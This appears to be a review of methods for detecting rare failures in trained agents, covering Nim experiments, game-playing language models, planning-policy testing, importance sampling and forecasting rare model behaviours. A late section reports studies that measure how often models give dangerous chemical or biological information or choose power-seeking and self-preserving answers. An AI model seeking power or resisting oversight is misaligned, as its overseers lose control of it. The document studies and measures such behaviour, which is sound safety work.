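In Nim, the nim-sum identifies every winning move, so it is easy to check whether an agent that wins also plays correctly in every position. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call an agent a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An *expert* plays optimally from every legal position, including those a champion could avoid by steering the game towards positions it knows.

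One of their examples has a heap of two objects and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both objects from the heap of two. After that, every move takes exactly one object, and the first player is certain to take the last one. An agent that has memorised the opening move is therefore a champion. To be an expert, it must also handle positions in which the heap of two remains but some of the heaps of one are gone. In those positions, it should take both objects from the heap of two if the number of heaps of one is even, and one object from it if the number is odd.

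Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13. They measured playing strength with Elo ratings, which depend on results against other players, in this case earlier versions of the same agent. They also checked how often the network's top-ranked move was a winning one and how often the network correctly identified which player was winning.

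| Heaps | Possible positions | Elo rating | Favourite move | Correct judgements of who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | Much better than random | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Advantage over random shrank | Above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Levelled off after about 420 rounds | Almost the same as random | About 50% |

Each new agent only has to beat its predecessors, so the ratings rise on every board, even though the seven-heap network's top-ranked moves were hardly better than random ones.

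Zhou and Riis compare the last column with a 50% baseline, which is too low. The player to move loses only when the nim-sum is zero, which is true of 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions, so calling every position a win would score 90%, as much as the trained network scored. If the test positions for the larger boards were a uniform sample, the same answer would score about 93%. The accuracy of the favourite move is therefore better evidence of what the networks learned.

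Search did not always correct the networks' mistakes. In a five-heap position with 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 objects, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The network gave taking eight, which loses, a 97.4% probability. After 4.2 million simulations, the search hadn't identified the winning move. The published percentages imply that it tried that move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in total. A backward calculation would solve the game almost instantly, since it has only 3,840 positions.

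In a six-heap position, the network also favoured losing moves, but less confidently, and the search found the win within 65,536 simulations. On the starting board with seven heaps, the network gave all moves nearly equal probabilities. Zhou and Riis report that the search found none of the three winning moves in 4.2 million simulations. They misidentify one of the three (the player should take three objects from the heap of 9, not seven), but the search gave each of the other two only about 1% of its simulations.

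### Rarity, parity and the evidence for each

Self-play makes most states rare. If players chose evenly among seven moves at every turn, any given six-move opening would occur about once in 118,000 games. Real players favour some moves, which makes visits to states less even. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted how often AlphaZero agents visited each board state while training on Connect Four and Pentago. The counts followed Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. With an exponent of 1, the thousandth most common state would get a thousandth as many visits as the most common.

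Zhou and Riis propose a different cause for the failures in Nim. Computing the nim-sum requires the *parity* of each binary column, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing one digit reverses the parity, so seeing all the digits but one gives no information about it. In chess or Go, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. Neural networks learn by gradual adjustment, but a partly correct parity rule brings little or no reward. Self-play also produces wrong labels, and Zhou and Riis found in earlier work that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's performance on parity to the level of guessing.

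The first of two control experiments on the five-heap board replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for each position. With the same training procedure, the table's top-ranked moves were right in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. This is good evidence that the network added errors. But the table's accuracy also rose steadily as training covered more positions, so lack of experience mattered too.

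In the second control, each player could take objects only from their own heaps. The best strategy is to take one object at a time, and the network learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis see this as support for the parity explanation, but the support is limited because "always take one" is much easier to learn than most rules, whether or not they involve parity. A better control would be a game whose best strategy is as complicated as Nim's but doesn't depend on parity.

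Neither parity nor rarity explains all the results. Parity can't easily explain why Leela made more errors at decision depths with fewer positions, or why the Go network that Shih and colleagues studied misjudged a rare capturing pattern. Wrong opening moves in Connect Four and Chomp can't be due to rarity, nor can the seven-heap network's failure on a starting board that occurred in every game. Those errors more likely come from wrong labels, too little training or a rule that is hard to learn.

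Zhou and Riis call the difficulty with parity a "representational bottleneck", but they mention earlier networks with hand-set weights that compute parity exactly. The difficulty is therefore in learning the rule rather than storing it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) makes a similar point about whole games. Its network achieves the exact game value from all 104,399 unfinished positions of a small Connect Four, with four columns, five rows and three in a row to win, but it needs a table of exceptions for 751 of them, or 0.7%. In 4×4 Othello, the exceptions cover 5.6% of the positions in which a player can move. These boards are small enough to check completely, so the result doesn't show how large a network perfect play would need on a full board.

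### Language models

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine language models on tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. For tic-tac-toe and Nim, they used exact search to check whether each move was optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. The six smaller models each played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a perfect opponent. They chose an optimal move 88% to 99.5% of the time in tic-tac-toe and 95.5% to 100% of the time in Nim. The three larger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly.

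Parity is therefore not a barrier for every neural network. A language model can write out the nim-sum calculation step by step, and may have learned the rule from text, whereas Zhou and Riis's network had to discover it from the results of games. But the Nim test was narrow, because every game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have a nim-sum of zero. A model that moved first against the perfect opponent never had a winning move, so only the games in which it moved second could reveal a mistake. For two of the smaller models with perfect scores, the published confidence interval corresponds to about 145 scored moves. These results are better evidence that a model is a champion, in Zhou and Riis's terms, than that it is an expert.

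Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game to test whether the models were only recalling familiar positions. Players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add to 30 wins. The numbers fit a magic square, so the game is identical to tic-tac-toe apart from its presentation. The share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 78.5% for GPT-5 nano and from 90% to 78% for GPT-OSS, but rose from 95% to 98.6% for Qwen 3.5. Some models depend on how the game is presented, but memory of the usual board can't account for all the good play.

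A good record against one opponent can also hide a language model's errors. The small model in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* chose an optimal move only 77% of the time but drew all 16 of its games against one larger model. Before training, it had forfeited 121 of 160 games, so part of its improvement came from learning to make legal moves.

Connect Four was much harder for the three larger models. Each won all ten of its games against a random player but none of its ten against a tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. Against the tree search, the models lasted about ten of their own moves on average, whereas a game played perfectly by both sides lasts 41 moves, counting both players' moves. The model moved first in half of the games and so could have forced a win. With no wins in 30 games, the models' average win rate against this opponent could still be as high as about 10%,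 and newer models may do better.

Rada and Lisý reported only game outcomes for Connect Four, because they considered the game too large to score each move exactly. But the solver that Boige and colleagues used evaluates most positions in less than a tenth of a second, so researchers could measure language models' regret in Connect Four move by move.

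## Looking for rare failures where the best policy is unknown

Exact oracles exist for small games, for the last stages of larger ones, and for tasks that a designer has built around a known solution. There are good reasons to doubt that results from such tasks apply to a delivery robot or a language model. People train a policy mainly when they can't compute a good one, so the tasks with exact oracles tend to be those where nobody needs a learned policy. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) tested neural networks on standard planning problems, and computing the best plans was infeasible for most of those problems. Errors in large tasks may also differ in kind from those in small ones. An agent can visit most states of a small task many times, but in a large task almost every state it meets is new. Its mistakes then depend more on how well it generalises from similar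 states than on how often it has seen a particular one, and Song's blackjack table did not generalise at all.

An error rate measured on one task therefore doesn't carry over to another. Even among tasks with oracles, error rates range from 54% of blackjack cells for Song's agent to 0.0035% of four-piece endgame positions for the strongest chess program that Haque and colleagues tested.

The return gap is a sum over states however many there are, so averaging can hide rare errors in a large task just as it can in a small one. A researcher can still choose test states independently of the agent's own visits, compare the agent with a reference in each, and record the size of each error. Without V∗, however, the researcher has to use a weaker reference.

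### The agent's own best episodes

When the best possible return is unknown, the best return the agent has already obtained can be used instead. Berseth (2025) does this in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* to distinguish whether an agent scored poorly because it never found good behaviour or because it found some and failed to learn from it.

In a deterministic task, replaying the actions of the best episode from the same start gives the same return, which proves that the optimum is at least that high. In a task with random outcomes, the best episode may have been lucky, so Berseth averages the top 5% of returns, either from all of training or from recent experience only. To compare tasks with different scales, Berseth divides the shortfall by the improvement that was available:

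gap = (best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − initial policy)

If an agent scores 100 before training, its best experience is worth 1,100 and its trained policy averages 420, the gap is (1,100 − 420)/(1,100 − 100) = 0.68. Berseth found a gap of about this size for DQN and PPO on a representative set of five Atari games. Across the harder tasks, the best experience was worth two to three times as much as the learned policy. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that common algorithms handle well, showed almost no gap.

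Rewarding the agents for exploring raised their returns but widened the gap, and so did using larger networks. Berseth concludes that the agents were often limited by failing to learn enough from the good experience they already had.

Part of the gap has other causes. In two simplified Atari games, DQN did much better once Berseth switched off its exploratory actions, and in one of them it came close to the top 5%. Luck can also create a gap even when the policy is already optimal. In blackjack, a perfect player's best 5% of hands each pay at least 1.5 bets, because naturals and winning doubles make up more than 5% of hands. By this measure, the player would seem to fall about 1.5 bets short per hand.

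The method needs only a record of returns, not a model of the task. But it compares returns from the start of an episode, so it can't identify the states where the agent goes wrong. A gap of zero also doesn't show that the agent is optimal. For example, a commuter who has only cycled has no gap, even though the train would be almost ten minutes faster on average.

### Proving a mistake with a better continuation

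*Action-policy testing* checks individual states. Many earlier tests looked for failures such as crashes, but some crashes are unavoidable by the time the test begins. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore count a state as a *bug* only if some other policy would do better from there. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) similarly uses a search planner to check, when an agent fails a task, whether any sequence of actions would have reached the goal.

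A state with zero regret can still be a bug, because the definition of a bug includes mistakes the policy makes later. This matters when an agent can go round in circles. Suppose two rooms each have an exit and a door to the other room, and the only aim is to get out eventually. Going to the other room has zero regret, because the agent can still leave from there. But an agent that always does this never gets out. Both rooms are bugs by the definition of Steinmetz and colleagues, but the sum over states doesn't detect the failure because its proof assumes that the episode ends.

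To prove that a state is a bug, a tester must find something better than the policy's behavior. Suppose the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 15, and no plan can cost less than 10. The policy may still be optimal, because the lowest-cost plan might cost 15. But if a search finds a plan that costs 12, the policy's cost is at least 3 higher than necessary. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that optimistic bounds like the 10 don't help with this kind of proof, even when the tester also compares the state with another one.

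One of their tests tries every sequence of up to two actions from a state and then lets the policy continue. If any resulting plan is shorter than the policy's plan, the state counts as a bug. Another test gives the policy's plan to Aras, an existing program that tries to shorten plans. They generated test states by taking random walks of up to five steps from states they already had.

A policy that solves every benchmark task can still perform badly from other states. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy solved all 35 benchmark tasks, but Aras found a better plan from 90% of the test states. In Scanalyzer, the policy solved all 50 benchmark tasks but failed to reach the goal from 4% of the test states chosen by plain random walks, and from 28.5% of those chosen by walks that favoured states where it performed badly. All of these failures were from states that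 had a solution. The gap between the two figures shows that the bug rate depends on how the tester picks states, so neither figure estimates how often the policy would fail in use.

A confirmed bug is as certain as a mistake found with an exact oracle, and the better plan gives a lower bound on how far the policy falls short of optimal. Without an exact oracle, though, the tester can't show that the other states are free of bugs. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem, the two-step search found a better plan than the policy's from 49% of the states the policy could solve, while Aras did so from only 20%. The true share of states with bugs could be higher than 49%.

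More recently, *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a trained policy with versions saved earlier in its training. If an earlier version does better from some state, the final policy has a bug there. The test can also switch between versions along the way, because even a version that never reaches the goal may handle part of the route better. This method was competitive with the best existing tests, and combining it with them worked better still.

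### Comparing a state with an easier one

A tester can also prove that a policy made a mistake by comparing its behaviour in two related states. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs in which any solution for the harder state also works for the easier one. For example, a car might drive safely down a road with an obstacle but crash after the tester removes the obstacle. The crash was avoidable, because the actions that worked before would have worked again.

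The comparison can also show a minimum for how far the policy's cost is above optimal. Suppose the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 20 from the harder state and 26 from the easier one. The best plan from the easier state costs at most 20, so the policy's cost there is at least 6 above optimal. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) builds such comparisons automatically for planning problems and passes cost limits from one test state to another.

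The proof holds only if the second state is easier. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, applied the method to CartPole by reducing the pole's starting angle. It found more than 100 cases in which the agent balanced the pole from the larger angle but not the smaller one. A smaller angle is usually easier, but it may not be if the pole is swinging back fast enough to overshoot. Some of these cases might therefore not be mistakes.

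Random outcomes also weaken the proof. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) run the policy N times from each of two states and report a bug if the easier state gives the lower return in all N pairs of runs. If both states have the same distribution of returns, this happens by chance with a probability of at most (1/2)ᴺ. With ten runs from each state, testing 1,000 such pairs of states would produce at most about one false alarm on average.

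### Starting in states the agent seldom reaches

Researchers who can start episodes in any state can observe the agent in states it would almost never reach on its own. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) used such tests to choose among policies saved during training on ten planning problems. They compared picking the policy that solved the most validation tasks with a rule that also counted performance from extra states within those tasks.

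In Miconic, a lift-scheduling problem, the policies chosen with the extra states solved all 70 test tasks. A reference group of policies, picked in hindsight for solving the most test tasks, also solved all 70, so the number of solved tasks doesn't distinguish the two groups. On a separate set of extra states, however, the first group was provably suboptimal in 47.5% of the states and the reference group in 69.3%.

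The differences were smaller in most of the other problems, and the extra tests did not always lead to a better choice of policy. In Spanner, policies chosen using the extra tests solved an average of 73 of the 84 test tasks, compared with 82 for policies chosen only by how many validation tasks they solved.

Training from chosen starting states can also correct errors. Eniser and colleagues (2025) began some training episodes in states where testing had found a bug. They kept these to less than half of all episodes, and used fewer when returns were fluctuating, so that the agent would not forget how to play from the normal start. At similar levels of reward, this method produced clearly fewer bugs than ordinary training in two of six tasks, slightly fewer in two more, and mixed results in the other two. High-reward policies became slightly less common.

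These counts appear to come from the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points. An agent could therefore improve on those states without improving elsewhere, so a fairer test would use states not used in training. Like Kakade and Langford's restarts, the method also usually requires a simulator. Because the researcher decides how often each state comes up, the results don't show how often the agent would encounter it in use.

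### Searching for failures

Random testing is slow when failures are rare, because it may spend most episodes on safe starting states. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which starting states would lead to failure. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, which was too few falls to train a predictor.

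They solved this by learning from weaker versions of the agent. The humanoid fell often early in training, and records of those falls were already available. The predictor learned how the risk of failure depended on the starting state and the stage of training. To find a failure of the final agent, the researchers drew a batch of ordinary starting states, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

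The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which retried the starting states that had caused failures in training, typically needed about 10,000 episodes. It found no failures in one agent, because that agent had learned to handle all of those states but still failed in others.

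The search relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways, so it could miss failures that appear only late in training, such as an agent forgetting dangers, which Lipton and colleagues described.

Many later methods use *fuzzing*, a software testing technique that makes small changes to inputs in search of a crash. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) describes one such procedure. The program slightly changes a starting state, runs the policy from there, and records the new state if the run ends in a crash. Otherwise, it checks whether the return fell or the run passed through unfamiliar states, either of which suggests that further changes might uncover a failure. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) applies fuzzing to a fixed policy using only its actions, so the tester doesn't need access to the network's parameters.

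These searches find episodes in which the agent actually fails, which is the most direct kind of evidence. Unless a failure was clearly avoidable, someone still has to show that a better policy would have succeeded. The searches also don't measure how common failures are. The guided search found a fall within 33 episodes because it looked for dangerous starts, so its result doesn't mean that the humanoid normally falls once in every 33 episodes.

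### Estimating a one-in-a-million rate

*Importance sampling* can turn a deliberately unrepresentative test into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The researcher draws dangerous starting states more often than they would normally occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the normal probability of starting state x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate from n episodes is

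estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ cₜ × p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)

where cₜ is 1 if episode t ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one start in 100,000 is icy, and a driving agent crashes in 10% of icy starts and never in any others. Its crash rate is 0.00001 × 0.1, or one in a million. A test of 1,000 randomly sampled episodes has a 99.9% chance of showing no crashes.

Now suppose half of the 1,000 test episodes have icy starts. About 50 of them end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.000001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 14% of that value. Ordinary testing would need about 53 million episodes to be as precise.

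In this example, all the crashes happen on ice, so testing only icy starts would be even more efficient. In general, if f(x) is the probability of failure from state x, the variance of the estimate is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). Uesato and colleagues used their predictor in place of the unknown f. An inaccurate predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as every starting state that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected.

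An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many tests, but it can still be too low in almost every individual test. Suppose the agent also crashes in one of every 500,000 starts without ice, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true crash rate is then about three in a million. The test includes only about 500 starts without ice, so it has a 99.9% chance of missing these crashes. When it misses them, the estimate is still about one in a million, with the same small standard error. In the rare test that does include such a crash, the crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002.

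Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of ordinary episodes. Estimating the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 guided episodes or 11,000 ordinary ones. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 guided episodes or 510,000 ordinary ones. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

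They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. With the guided estimates, the researchers could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked using ordinary testing.

To guard against a poor predictor, they suggest running ordinary and guided tests side by side, and relying on the ordinary result if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It doesn't help if a problem is too rare for ordinary testing to find and the predictor also misses it.

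### Extrapolating from the worst of a small sample

Each query to a language model is a state, and a widely used model may receive billions of queries after being tested on only a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's worst behaviour across a large set of queries from its behaviour on a much smaller one.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can learn from this probability even when no failure has occurred. A query with a probability of 1% is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, although both will probably give a safe answer on a single try.

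The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities. Each probability p becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the largest scores, the method assumes a straight-line relationship

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so it is forecast to halve again to 2 for the worst of 10,000 queries and to 1 for the worst of 100,000. Those queries would produce the behaviour 1% and 10% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than about 0.01% of the time.

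Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

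The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. The absolute errors were small, averaging below 0.02, because most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful answer, which was usually tiny.

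In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

They also tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 0.14. Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model would do when acting freely.

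The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model gets in use. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or users who find new uses for the model, would break that assumption. The method also assumes that the worst queries in a large set continue the trend of the worst in a small one. If one query in 100,000 triggers an unrelated fault, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including such a query, and the rest may give no hint of the fault. The experiments tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries, so a forecast from thousands of queries to billions would go well beyond them.

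### Finding, estimating and ruling out

Few of these methods provide both the examples of failures needed to fix an agent and the failure rate needed to decide whether to use it.

| Method | Finds specific failures | Estimates their frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Best past episodes | No, only a shortfall from the start | No |
| Better continuations and easier states | Yes, with proof that the policy could do better | No |
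| Chosen starting states | Yes, if the tester can recognise a failure | No |
| Learned search and fuzzing | Yes, but some may be unavoidable | No |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Yes, if the test covers every important kind of failure |
| Extrapolation from the worst cases | No, but it identifies the riskiest queries tested | Yes, if the trend continues |

None of these methods can prove that there are no failures. Ordinary testing can set an upper limit on the failure rate, using the rule of three, but that limit applies only to the test conditions.

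An optimistic bound can sometimes prove that a policy is optimal from a given state, though it can't prove that the policy has made a mistake. For example, if every plan from a state needs at least 10 steps and the policy's plan takes 10, no shorter plan exists and the policy is optimal from there. To prove a whole policy optimal, someone would have to show that it matches the bound in every reachable state or find a general argument that covers them all, like the nim-sum proof.
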